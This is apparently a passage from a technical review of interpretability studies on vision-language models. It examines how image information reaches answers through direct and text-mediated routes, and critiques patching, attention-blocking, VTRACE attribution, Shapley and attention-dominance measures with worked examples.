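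LLaVA-1.5-7B seems to depend less on this detour for relations. On one set of relation questions about COCO photographs, blocking the text-to-target flow lowered its score by 22.7 points, close to the 26.1-point drop from blocking the visual-to-text flow. On the same set, Qwen3-VL-4B gained 0.7 points when the text-to-target flow was blocked and lost 27.5 when the visual-to-text flow was blocked.

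The leak also affects the patching results. When the researchers patch the text tokens in every layer, the role markers can still attend to the original image, so an answer that follows the image may not have come through the visual-to-target flow. Kim and colleagues' finding that "ASSISTANT" collects image information when LLaVA names the main object makes this plausible for recognition. In the single-layer results, patching the image tokens still works in late layers, which narrows the possibility somewhat, since any role marker that relays the object's identity must pick it up late.

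The noise test doesn't have this problem, because the special tokens attend only to noise and the patched text. The information must therefore start in the text tokens, whatever path it takes to the target position.

#### An unexplained result in LLaVA

Blocking the visual-to-text flow in LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered its accuracy on synthetic recognition from 100% to 24.5%, its score without an image. Blocking the visual-to-target flow lowered it by only 0.5 points. These results conflict with the model's patching curves for recognition, which look like those of the direct route. Blocking the visual-to-text flow had no effect on Qwen3-VL-4B or InternVL3.5-4B.

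Salazar and colleagues don't explain this. LLaVA may need the text tokens to find the shape, a role their patches couldn't detect. Or the block may disrupt the attention pattern, as Fan and colleagues suggested for early layers. Using Kim and colleagues' averaged keys and values would help distinguish these explanations.

### How far this reconciles the earlier studies

The patching results suggest that much of the conflict between Zhang and colleagues' knockouts and Neo and colleagues' knockouts comes from the different questions they asked. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types list the possible answers, and a fourth asks where something is in a photograph. Patching finds the text-mediated route in these conditions. Neo and colleagues asked open questions about objects and started the model's reply with "It is a", which matches the condition where patching finds the direct route.

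The fit is good but incomplete, because Salazar and colleagues didn't test comparison or logic questions, the other two types in Zhang and colleagues' study. The redundancy also makes Neo and colleagues' result harder to explain. When they blocked the links from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the last position in every layer, LLaVA-1.5 kept only 67% of its performance. If the text held a full copy of the answer, the loss should have been close to zero, as it was for Qwen3-VL-4B on questions from the same source. LLaVA's copy may be worse. The scoring may also matter, since Salazar and colleagues chose the highest-ranked answer from a fixed list of objects, which makes it easier for a model to answer correctly despite a block.

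More generally, patching can mislead about which route a model uses, because it makes two sources of information conflict when they normally agree. Suppose "red" and "blue" are the only possible answers, the image tokens add 8 logits to "red", and the text tokens add 4 logits to whichever colour they hold. In a normal run, "red" leads by 12 logits, a third of which come from the text. Patching the text tokens to hold "blue" still leaves "red" ahead by 4 logits, and "blue" gets a probability of only 0.018. The restoration score is about 0.02 and the top answer always matches the image, so the text seems to contribute nothing.

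A score near zero therefore shows only that the image overrides the text when their answers differ. The target position may still use the text when both hold the same answer. Intermediate results would be more informative, but most of the shares in the first table are close to 0% or 100%.

The experiments also have the model predict only one token. As a partial check, Salazar and colleagues supplied the start of a sentence, such as "The star is located at the", and patched those words along with the question. The main routes stayed the same. But because the model didn't write those words itself, the test gives little evidence about information that a model collects while writing its own sentence.

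Model size seems to matter less. In Qwen3-VL-32B, patched text determined 0% of recognition answers, 100% of synthetic relation answers and 94.1% of localisation answers for photographs. The 8-billion-parameter version was similar, except that the text determined only 79.5% of synthetic relation answers. These larger models were tested only with all text tokens patched, so it is unclear whether they have the same redundancy.

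### Location in the words of the question

Other patching studies show more precisely what information the text tokens carry in spatial questions. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, paired photographs with their mirror images and asked whether one object was to the left or right of another. They swapped the hidden states of all image tokens, all text tokens, or just the words naming the objects.

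Swapping image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, while swapping text tokens had more effect later. The object words mattered only in a narrow band of middle layers. This agrees with the text-mediated route that Salazar and colleagues found for relations, and suggests that words such as "dog" hold the location for a few layers before the model passes it on.

Their measure is like the restoration score, except that it tracks how far the original answer's probability falls. They also ran a control in which the second image had different colours instead of a mirrored layout, and the measure ranged from about −20 to 20, probably because its denominator, the difference between the two unpatched runs, was close to zero. If the original answer's probability is 0.90 in one unpatched run and 0.88 in the other, a stray change of 0.1 becomes a score of 5 or −5. Scores of this type are meaningful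 only when the two images lead to clearly different answers.

To isolate the location, Kang and colleagues placed each of $N$ objects in every cell of a 4-by-4 grid and recorded the hidden state of its name. They then computed what they call a spatial ID for each cell:

$$\Delta(i,j)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left[\phi_o(i,j)-\bar\phi_o\right]$$

Here $\phi_o(i,j)$ is the state of the word for object $o$ when the object is in cell $(i,j)$, and $\bar\phi_o$ is the average over all cells. Subtracting the average removes the word's meaning and leaves the object's location.

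Adding the spatial ID for the wrong side to the hidden state of the word naming an object reversed a median of about 64% of answers across 11 models, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. As written, the formula makes the added vector five times as long as the state it changes, which may be why random vectors reversed so many answers. The experiment shows that these models can get an object's location from the hidden state of its name, but because the added vector is so large, the result is weaker evidence of how much they normally do so.

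The models' errors are better evidence on that point. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2-Vision, wrong answers tended to occur when the hidden states of the object words already encoded the wrong relative position, which the later layers apparently used.

### Where the location comes from

Cui and colleagues traced the location back to the image tokens. Again using Qwen2-VL-7B and rows of three coloured squares, they patched the left and right sides of the picture with states from a second picture. Each side received states from the opposite side of the second picture, where the square had the same colour. If the image tokens carry information about order, the model should name the wrong square.

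Patching only the tokens that cover the squares didn't reliably change the answer. Also patching the strips of background above and below the squares switched the answer, at any layer up to about 24. The model therefore uses the order information that classifiers can detect in the background. Patching or blocking only an object's own tokens may miss much of what the image contributes to a spatial question.

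They also found redundancy here. They removed the order information from the encoder's output by taking each square's tokens from a picture where that square stood alone in the middle, and the background tokens from an empty picture. Accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, where guessing gives 33%. After this, patching only the squares' tokens did change the answer in layers 11 to 20, so the language model had built some order information of its own. Unlike the other models, Pixtral-12B seemed to depend on its language model for order even with normal images, and it answered only 55% of these questions correctly.

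The researchers then strengthened the order information in all the image tokens of real photographs. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors on left-right and above-below questions, compared with 13.1% for random directions. However, these figures use the best strength for each question, chosen with knowledge of the answer. With one strength fixed in advance, the method corrected 10 of 31 left-right errors and 8 of 21 above-below errors, while random directions corrected 5 and 4, respectively. The effect on photographs is probably real, but much smaller than the 54.5% figure.

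### Two routes as stages of one process

Kang and colleagues found location information in the text, while in Cui and colleagues' work the target position seems to take a colour from the image. Salazar and colleagues attribute this contrast to the difference between relation questions and recognition questions. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account, in which a single answer needs both routes.

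They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked, for example, "What is the letter inside the star?" The two runs differed in both the image and the question. They arranged the letters so that patching in the requested shape, the layout, the answer's location or the answer itself would each produce a different letter. This design can detect location information carried by the text tokens, which is impossible when the object is in the same place in both runs.

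The process had three steps:

1. **Finding the panel.** At the word "star", a few heads compare the request with the image. Replacing the outputs of 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 made the model answer from the other run's location in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads.
2. **Passing on the location.** Other heads carry the location to the target position, a colon after "Answer". Replacing the values that 16 of these heads read moved the answer to the other location in 87.5% of cases.
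3. **Reading the letter.** At the colon, a further 32 heads use the location to read the panel. When these heads received the other image's values, the model gave the letter from that image in 93.7% of cases.

The location thus takes the text-mediated route, and the letter takes the direct route. This could explain much of the pattern in Salazar and colleagues' results. "Left" is a location, so a relation question is nearly answered once the text tokens hold the locations. The name of a shape has to come from the image, however the model located the shape. For "What colour is the door?", the model would presumably locate the door while processing the word "door", then read "red" from the image at the target position.

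Gandikota and colleagues also tested the redundancy by blocking the two paths to the letter separately and together. When they blocked every head at the colon from the image, 98.5% of answers survived. When they instead blocked the tokens between "star" and the colon, 96.4% survived. When they blocked both these tokens and the 32 reading heads, only 2.6% survived.

Gandikota and colleagues looked for other heads at the colon that might take over when the 32 were blocked, and found none. The backup came from the tokens between the letter and the colon, which already held information about the letter. Those tokens include the markers between the user's turn and the model's, so part of this backup may lie in the special tokens that Salazar and colleagues left out. This test didn't separate the markers from the other tokens.

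### Use, necessity and sufficiency

The direction of a patch also affects what it shows. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying states from a normal run into a corrupted one shows which states are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted states into a normal run shows which are necessary to maintain it. Salazar and colleagues also test which route the model uses, with two normal images that lead to different answers.

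| Question | Experiment | Result for recognition in Qwen3-VL-4B, synthetic images | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use:** which tokens does the answer follow? | Patch the text tokens with states from another normal image | The answer follows the image in 100% of cases | A weaker source can lose every conflict and still contribute when both agree |
| **Necessity:** can the model answer without this flow? | Block the visual-to-target flow | Accuracy doesn't change | A redundant copy can hide the loss, and a block can do damage unrelated to the missing information |
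| **Sufficiency:** do these tokens hold enough for the answer? | Replace the image with noise and patch in the real text states | Accuracy is 100% | The model may rely on these tokens only when the image gives it nothing else |

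## Following image information through a long answer

The patching and blocking experiments so far mostly study the prediction of a single word, but a long answer has many target positions. Suppose the model writes, "The house has a red door, so the answer is red." It predicts the first "red" at the position holding "a". It then adds "red" to the sequence and runs that position through every layer, and all later positions can attend to it. Each generated token is therefore a prediction target first, and then a source of information for later predictions.

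In a long answer, the text-mediated route can also run through words the model has already generated. If the model calls a door in a photograph "red", that word would carry information about the photograph even if the image were removed. The word's position can also attend to the image, so its hidden state may hold information the word doesn't express, such as where the door is.

### Attention from one word to the next

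In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) gave models a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle, and asked them to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle. At each step, the researchers separately added up the current position's attention to four groups of tokens (the image, the puzzle, the instruction and the earlier output), averaging over all layers and heads. They then subtracted each group's average over all steps, so that a sink that always received high attention wouldn't dominate the plot.

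Attention to the image peaked when the models produced the fruit's name, and attention to the puzzle when they produced the number. When LLaVA-OneVision-7B had to give the number first, the puzzle peak came first. Attention to the instruction rose at the start and again between the two tasks. Attention to earlier output grew throughout, but some of that growth is automatic because this group starts empty and gains a token at every step.

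Attention to the image also stayed high one step after the model chose "strawberry", when that word was the input. This fits the idea that the model gathers more image information at a new word's position after choosing the word.

Gupta and colleagues then blocked attention to the image in two ways. The narrow block stops only the current position from attending to the image, so earlier text tokens can still pass on image information they have collected. The wide block stops every position after the image from attending to it, so image information can't pass through the earlier text either. The table gives the percentage of fruits named correctly.

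| Model | No block | Narrow block at the fruit's name | Wide block at the fruit's name | Wide block at "The fruit in the image is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8 | 36.1 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 | 69.5 |

In both 7-billion-parameter models, the wide block lowered the score by about 18 points more than the narrow one did. Text tokens therefore held a partly usable copy of the fruit's identity, much like the redundant copy that Salazar and colleagues found for one-word answers.

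The smallest model scored higher when it lost more information, so accuracy can be unreliable here. Under the narrow block, it more often answered that there was no fruit or gave a word from the puzzle, as in "the fruit in the image is money". The Qwen models sometimes corrected themselves later in the sentence, after the block had ended. The scoring counted these answers as correct, so their scores overstate what they could name during the block.

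Blocking earlier output instead made LLaVA-OneVision-7B start repeating "the fruit", and the share of prompts in which it named any fruit fell from 93.8% to 25.9%. The model needs its earlier words to continue the sentence coherently, so a large drop from blocking them isn't evidence that they carried image information.

#### Raising attention at the right moment

In a harder task, a caption contradicts the picture about where something is, and the model has to report both versions. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got both right in only 21.3% of cases, and it attended mostly to the caption even while describing the picture. Gupta and colleagues multiplied its attention to the image at the first token of the spatial relation in the picture, and its attention to the caption at the first token of the relation in the caption, then rescaled the weights to sum to one. The boosted source's share of attention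 rose about elevenfold, which would take a 5% share to 55%.

Accuracy on both parts rose to 49.8%. The gain was smaller in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 50.7% to 53.4%. Raising attention to the image at every step lowered accuracy to 8.6% and 16.1%, so more attention to the image isn't always better. However, this comparison changes both the duration and the timing of the boost. Boosting for a single step at the wrong moment would test timing by itself. Using the method also requires knowing in advance which token will express the relation, which a fixed response format makes possible.

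### Removing the image partway through

Answers to reasoning questions can run to hundreds of tokens. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tracked attention in eight models as they generated such answers. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to earlier output kept growing. The decline also appeared when they used only the strongest attention across heads at each step, so averaging over many inactive heads doesn't explain it.

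A general decline can occur alongside brief returns to the image, such as the peaks that Gupta and colleagues found late in some answers. Sammani and Deligiannis averaged by token number, so if one answer has a peak at token 80 and another at token 140, the average can smooth out both. Gupta and colleagues grouped tokens by their role in the answer, which keeps such peaks visible.

To test whether the models still needed the image, Sammani and Deligiannis deleted the stored keys and values of all image tokens at a chosen step. Each model then continued from only the question and the text it had already generated. The table gives percent accuracy for some of the Qwen3-VL models.

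| Benchmark and model | Image kept | Removed at token 50 | Token 100 | Token 200 | Token 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath (mathematics), 8B | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| LogicVista (logic puzzles), 8B | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| LogicVista, 32B | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| HallusionBench (yes-or-no questions), 4B | 74.6 | 72.7 | 74.7 | 74.2 | 74.6 |

They conclude that models depend little on the image after about 200 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model's results support this, but the 32-billion-parameter model still lost 5.6 points on logic puzzles at that step and 4 points at token 300.

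Answer length makes some of the late results look stronger than they are. On HallusionBench, the 4-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 109 tokens, so most had probably ended before token 200, and removing the image at that point couldn't affect them. It would be better to measure accuracy only on answers still in progress when the image was removed.

As in other blocking experiments, any image information already stored at the positions of earlier words remains there. The test therefore shows that the model can finish the answer without further access to the image, but not whether it relies on the words themselves or on other information stored at their positions.

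The effect of removing image tokens also depends on which layers lose them. Removing them from the last five of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers throughout the answer left WeMath accuracy at about 73%, while removing them from the last fifteen lowered it to 52.1%.

### Which words depend on the image

Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, applied attention knockout to complete answers, blocking each flow in windows of nine layers. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes multiply. The average answer in their chart questions has 125 tokens. If each token loses 5% of its probability, the answer as a whole loses 99.84%, and almost any block looks devastating. They therefore take the $L$-th root, where $L$ is the number of tokens:

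$$\Delta=\frac{\hat p^{1/L}-p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}}\times100\%$$

Here $p$ is the answer's probability in the normal run and $\hat p$ its probability under the block. In the example, $\Delta$ is −5%.

Taking the root makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it can hide a large change in a single decisive word. If a block makes the one number read from a chart 100 times less likely and leaves the other 124 tokens unchanged, $\Delta$ is only −3.6%, a smaller drop than if every token became 4% less likely.

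The experiments used correct answers from LLaVA-1.5-13B, Llama 3.2-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In image captions, all three models depended on the visual-to-target flow even after the text tokens had taken in image information. Continued direct access to the image makes sense here because a caption keeps introducing new objects.

For chart questions, they measured how much the visual-to-text flow mattered for the whole chain of reasoning, and then for the final answer alone, with the reasoning supplied as input. It mattered much less for the final answer, and hardly at all in Llama and Qwen. This fits the idea that the models were using the written reasoning instead of the image. However, a correct chain often already states the result, and then the model only has to copy it.

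They also scored the most frequent words individually. When they blocked the visual-to-text flow, Llama's probability for "examine" fell by 76.9% and for "look" by 69.9%, compared with 7.1% for "the" and 3.2% for "of". In captions, "setting" fell by 79.2% and "image" by only 0.3%, probably because so many captions begin with "The image".

Saporita and colleagues call the words with large drops visually grounded. That may be right for "near" in a caption, but it is doubtful for "examine". A model can begin a reasoning step in many ways, and a disturbance may make "look at" more likely than "examine" without changing the information the model extracts from the chart. Swapping in a different chart would help separate the two explanations. If "examine" stayed equally likely, its probability wouldn't depend on what the chart shows.

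### Describing the picture before reasoning

*Visual Thoughts* tests the effect of giving a model an explicit representation of the image before it reasons. This representation is a caption, a structured list of objects and relations, an edited copy of the image, or a new image generated by DALL-E 3.

All four helped on average. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 34.4% across the tests without an account, 38.6% with a caption and 42.3% with a generated image. GPT-4o rose from 56.8% to between 61.4% and 63.8%. But the baseline was at a disadvantage because its prompt included an instruction to avoid describing the picture. The edited images also came from outside tools, such as object detectors, which can add information the model had failed to extract.

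In one of the paper's examples, a science question given to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the last position's attention to the image fell almost to zero after layer 12, but its attention to the written description of the image stayed high in deeper layers. In a blocking example, cutting the links between the question and the description before layer 19 made a correct answer wrong, while cutting the flow from the image had no effect. Both results are consistent with image information reaching the answer through the description, but a handful of examples can't show how common this is.

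Human raters also scored 100 accounts. Accuracy was not significantly related to how faithfully an account reproduced the picture, but it correlated strongly with how clearly the account expressed the visual logic of the question. An account that leaves out most of the picture may therefore work well, as long as it keeps the details needed to answer the question.

### One map for the whole response

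The studies above measure selected words or average over many answers. *GLIMPSE* combines the evidence for every generated word in one response into a single heat map. For each word $t$, it carries gradient-weighted attention through the layers, giving more influence to heads whose attention falls on links with large gradients. This gives a score $R(t,v)$ for every image token $v$. It then takes a weighted average over the words:

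$$\tilde R(v)=\sum_t\beta_t R(t,v),\qquad \beta_t\propto p_t\,a_t$$

where $p_t$ is the model's probability for the word and $a_t$ is the word's average relevance to the prompt. This stops a long run of filler words from dominating the map. But it also gives less influence to words about which the model is unsure, even if the image tipped the balance between two alternatives, and a confident hallucination can get a large weight.

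On VQA-HAT, a set of questions about images with records of where people looked, the method improved the rank correlation with human attention by more than 46% over earlier methods. This supports the maps as plausible explanations, but the comparison doesn't test whether they are faithful.

The method also favours short routes. Its layer weights sum to one, so they shrink the contributions of longer routes the most, as small gradients do in Chefer and colleagues' method. The method therefore gives little weight to image information that passes through several generated words.

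### Summing every path with VTRACE

VTRACE, the method that Yuan and colleagues present in *Tracing the Evidence*, gives those longer routes much more credit. It analyzes a finished response in four steps.

**1. Subtract each modality's average contribution.** In each head, let $f_i$ be the value vector of token $i$ after the output matrix. VTRACE subtracts the average $f$ over all image tokens if $i$ is an image token, and the average over all prompt text tokens if $i$ is a prompt text token. The remainder, $\tilde f_i$, is the token's difference from its modality's average, so no patch gets credit for a component that every patch shares.

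**2. Build a token-to-token matrix.** For a source $i$ and a later token $j$,

$$W_{ij}=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\left[\sum_h\alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)}\,\tilde f_i^{(\ell,h)}\cdot\Delta_j^{(\ell)}\right]_+}{\lVert\Delta_j^{(\ell)}\rVert}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention weight and $\Delta_j$ is the total that attention adds at position $j$ in that layer. A source gets a high score if its contribution is large and points the same way as the total. The plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The first index of $W$ is the source, unlike in the earlier attention matrices, so all its nonzero entries lie above the diagonal.

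**3. Sum all paths.** After dividing $W$ by its largest entry to get $\widehat W$, VTRACE computes

$$R=\gamma\widehat W+\gamma^2\widehat W^2+\cdots=(I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1}-I$$

The entry $(\widehat W^2)_{ij}$ adds up the two-step paths from $i$ to $j$, the next power adds up the three-step paths, and so on. The factor $\gamma$ can reduce the weight of longer paths, but Yuan and colleagues set it to 1. The series is finite because every step leads to a later token, so no path in a sequence of $T$ tokens can have more than $T-1$ steps.

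The formula avoids having to trace each path separately. With $k$ tokens between a source and a target, there are $2^k$ possible paths, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 generated tokens.

**4. Rescaling image and text scores.** VTRACE scores each token by multiplying its total outgoing credit to the response by one plus its incoming credit. It then blanks out the image, the prompt text, and both together, and measures how far the response's log-probability falls in each case. Two-player Shapley values divide the joint fall between image and text. If the falls were 40, 20 and 80, the image would get 50 and the text 30. VTRACE then multiplies all the image scores by one number so that their share of the total matches the image's share of the joint fall, which is 62.5% in this example. The balance between image and text in the final map therefore comes from blanking the inputs, not from tracing the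 paths.

#### Three tokens by hand

Take a patch showing a cap, the generated word "badge" and the answer, in that order, with invented scores:

$$\widehat W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5&0.1\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \widehat W^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0.5\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The direct path from the cap to the answer scores 0.1. The path through "badge" scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. There are no longer paths, so with $\gamma=1$

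$$R=\widehat W+\widehat W^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5&0.6\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The cap's score is 0.6, five sixths of which comes through the model's own word.

That fraction depends on the division by the largest entry. Suppose two unrelated words elsewhere in the response had a link twice as strong as any of these. Every entry for these three tokens would halve, giving 0.05 for the direct path and 0.125 for the path through "badge". The indirect share would drop from 83% to 71%, although nothing about the tokens had changed. The scores are useful for ranking tokens, but they don't reliably measure how much of the information takes each path.

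#### Results

In one example with a picture of an officer, evidence from the cap passed through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the relevant patch 164th of 176. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and summing all paths raised it to 2nd.

The table compares VTRACE with attention rollout on MMStar, a benchmark chosen so that questions need the image, using Qwen3-VL-8B.

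| Tokens ranked | Measure | Rollout | VTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| Image only | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.439 | 0.352 |
| Image and question | Insertion | 0.501 | 0.581 |
| Image and question | Deletion | 0.273 | 0.180 |

The path sum contributes the most to VTRACE's performance. In a separate comparison of the method's parts, removing it lowered the insertion score with image and question tokens from 0.610 to 0.470. Removing the subtraction of averages or the rescaling lowered the score only to 0.599 and 0.602, respectively. On visual puzzles with InternVL3.5-8B, however, rollout had a slightly higher image-only insertion score than VTRACE, 0.622 against 0.617.

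Summing paths also raised the image's share of the answer's credit, from 0.7% with direct links to 6.2% with paths of up to eight steps and 8.5% with all paths. Part of this rise may be the same drift towards the start of the sequence that affects rollout. The better deletion and insertion scores are stronger evidence that the extra credit goes to useful tokens.

### What the scores establish when the reasoning is fixed

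Yuan and colleagues generate each response once, then blur image patches or replace question tokens with padding and measure the geometric mean of the response tokens' probabilities. They keep the response fixed in every test, so the model predicts each token from the original earlier words, however much of the image is blurred.

Suppose the response is "The door is red. Final answer: red." Blurring the door might lower the probability of the first "red" from 0.9 to 0.3, but the second would stay near 0.99 because the model can copy the first. A good deletion score therefore shows that the highly ranked patches support the words of this response, especially where it first mentions something, but not that the model would answer differently without them. If the door were blurred from the start, the model might write "The door is blue" and answer "blue", or it might still guess "red".

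A good score also does not mean that the model's reasoning is sound. VTRACE's deletion scores with image and question tokens were almost the same for correct answers (0.171) and incorrect ones (0.176). A ranking can identify the patches that led to an answer equally accurately whether the answer is right or wrong.

Fixing the words also hides a step in how image information reaches later words. At the position holding "a", the model may use the image in a late layer to choose "red". The information then enters the next position as the word itself, without passing through an attention link. $W$ contains only attention links, so if the position of "red" puts little weight on either the image or "a", the image gets little credit for anything that later depends on "red", even though it led the model to choose that word.

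Letting the model write a new response after each deletion would test the effect on the answer. Gupta and colleagues let their models continue freely after an intervention, as do Sammani and Deligiannis. But the new response may have different words in different places, which makes it hard to trace the change word by word.

Activation patching could test whether the hidden states of the words in an answer carry image information that isn't in the text. A researcher could take two photographs of houses with red doors, one with the door on the left and one with it on the right, and have the model process "The door is red" after each. Swapping the hidden states of those four words between the two runs would leave the text unchanged. If the model then gave the wrong side when asked where the door is, the swapped states would have carried information about the door's position.

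## Judging reliance on the image and on the text

A large text-to-target flow doesn't show that a model didn't use the image, because the flow may include information that the text tokens received from the image. For example, the token "door" may carry the information that the door in the photograph is red.

The opposite mistake is possible when the prompt comes before the image, because the visual-to-target flow may then carry information about the question. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* reports that, with this ordering, an object's image tokens can encode whether the object matters to the prompt. Adding or subtracting the vector that encodes this changed correct answers to counting, yes-or-no and spatial questions more often than random vectors did.

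An answer relies on the image to the extent that a different image would have changed the answer. The most direct ways to measure this therefore change the inputs and don't use attention.

### Removing or replacing the image

The simplest test is to ask the same questions without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) subtracts the accuracy without the image from the accuracy with it. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) instead calculates how much of the accuracy survives, after allowing for lucky guesses:

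$$\rho=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}$$

Here $a_{\text{image}}$ and $a_{\text{blind}}$ are the accuracies with and without the image, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. Without the image, one 3-billion-parameter model kept 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on multiple-choice problems from MathVerse, a set of mathematics questions with diagrams. Correcting for guessing lowered these figures to 27% and 66%.

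One run without the image is weak evidence of whether a model needs the image to answer a given question. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran 522 visual tasks three times each without their images. The model passed 67 at least once but only 4 all three times, so most of the passes were luck.

The wording of the prompt also affects scores when the image is missing. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 visual questions from three benchmarks without supplying the images. The model scored lower on all three when the prompt included a statement that the image was missing and an instruction to guess.

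Removing the image can also remove more than the information being tested. Suppose a photograph shows a red fire engine and the model answers "red" to "What colour is the vehicle?" The model may have read the colour from the image, or it may have recognised a fire engine and given its usual colour. Without the photograph, "red" would become less likely in both cases. Recolouring the engine yellow would distinguish the two cases, because only a model that reads the colour would switch to "yellow".

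Comparing the whole image with no image can also miss reliance. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* that a word's probability can rise and then fall as more of the image is revealed. They rank the image's regions, reveal them one at a time, and add up how far the probability at each step is above the lowest probability in the sequence. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 give a score of 0.8, although the first and last are equal.

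The ranking favours regions that raise the word's probability, so random fluctuations also add to the score. It is also slow, because ranking 64 regions takes 2,080 runs of the model.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The two-player Shapley values that Yuan and colleagues use in VTRACE compare four runs: with both inputs, with only the image, with only the text, and with neither. If $v$ is the model's score for its answer, the image's credit is

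$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\big[v(I)-v(\varnothing)+v(I,T)-v(T)\big]$$

This averages the effect of adding the image to nothing and the effect of adding it to the text. The text's credit $\phi_T$ has the same form with $I$ and $T$ exchanged.

A large text share is poor evidence that the model is guessing, as the door question shows. Suppose the probability of "red" is 0.9 with both inputs, 0.3 with only the question, 0.1 with only the image and 0 with neither (these numbers are invented). The image then gets a credit of 0.35 and the text gets 0.55. The text gets more even though adding the image to the question raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, because without the question nothing tells the model to name a colour.

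Subtracting one credit from the other gives

$$\phi_I-\phi_T=v(I)-v(T)$$

so the runs with a single input decide which one gets more credit. The model's score with both inputs has no effect on that verdict.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) keeps the joint effect of the image and text separate instead of splitting it between them. In the door example, the image alone would get 0.1, the text alone 0.3, and the combination 0.5. It replaces inputs with counterfactual ones instead of blanks, and keeps the sign of each effect because restoring one input alone can make the answer less likely.

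Changing only the image is a simpler way to find out whether the model used it or guessed. In the example, that means comparing 0.9 with 0.3.

### Text dominance and the number of tokens

Attention-based indices can give a very different picture. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, define two. Let $A_T$ and $A_O$ be the total attention that the generated tokens give to the text tokens and the non-text tokens in the input, and let $|T|$ and $|O|$ be the numbers of those tokens. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) and the Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) are

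$$\text{MDI}=\frac{A_T/|T|}{A_O/|O|},\qquad \text{AEI}=\frac{A_T/(A_T+A_O)}{|T|/(|T|+|O|)}$$

The MDI, like the 0.03% figure for LLaVA, is a ratio of per-token averages. An MDI above 1 means the average text token gets more attention than the average image token. An AEI above 1 means the text's share of attention is larger than its share of the tokens.

On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions selected to need their images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an MDI of 33.10 in its last two layers, even though image tokens received 54.4% of the attention there. The prompts had on average 3,584 image tokens and about 119 text tokens, so each image token received about 0.015% of the attention and each text token about 0.38%, a ratio of 25. The reported MDI is higher because Wu and colleagues average the per-token figures prompt by prompt, which gives short prompts more influence.

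With these token counts, the image would need about 97% of the attention to bring the MDI down to 1. In the first two layers, the image got 95.1%, and the MDI was still 2.26.

For Kimi-VL, the main table gives a late-layer MDI of 28.39, but the per-token averages in the appendix imply about 2.8. This may be a misplaced decimal point.

#### Copying the tokens

Wu and colleagues suspected that redundant tokens cause text dominance. To test this, they repeated the non-text tokens five or ten times without changing the text. They did this for audio, time series and graphs, but not for images. The table shows the last two layers. The text shares after copying are derived from the reported AEI and token counts.

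| Input | MDI, original | MDI, ten copies | Text's share of attention, original | Text's share, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 1.16 | 8.70 | 51% | 41% |
| Time series | 3.52 | 16.25 | 92% | 88% |
| Graph | 0.20 | 1.35 | 86% | 81% |

The MDI rose sharply in all three cases while the text's share of attention fell. Copying diluted the attention on each non-text token but didn't shift overall attention towards the text.

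Averaging over heads can produce this effect by itself. Suppose one head attends only to text and another only to audio. Replacing the audio with ten copies of itself leaves the text head unchanged, but each audio token now gets a tenth of its former weight in the audio head. The MDI rises tenfold, although audio still gets half of all the attention.

#### Does a high MDI mean that the model neglects the image?

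Wu and colleagues sorted MMMU-Pro questions into five equal groups by LLaVA-1.5-7B's MDI and compared accuracy with and without the image.

| Group | MDI | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.7–1.8 | 15% | 20% |
| Highest fifth | 6.0–15.6 | 30% | 10% |

They conclude that the model misallocates its attention, attending least to the image when the image matters most. They call the MDI a diagnostic of attention rather than a causal measure, and advise caution because the result comes from one model and one benchmark.

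Another explanation, that attention per token doesn't measure reliance, fits the result at least as well. If a high MDI meant that the model was relying on the text, removing the image should have done the least damage in the fifth with the highest MDI, but it did the most. With the image, the model was also twice as accurate there as in the lowest fifth, which is surprising if it was underusing evidence it needed.

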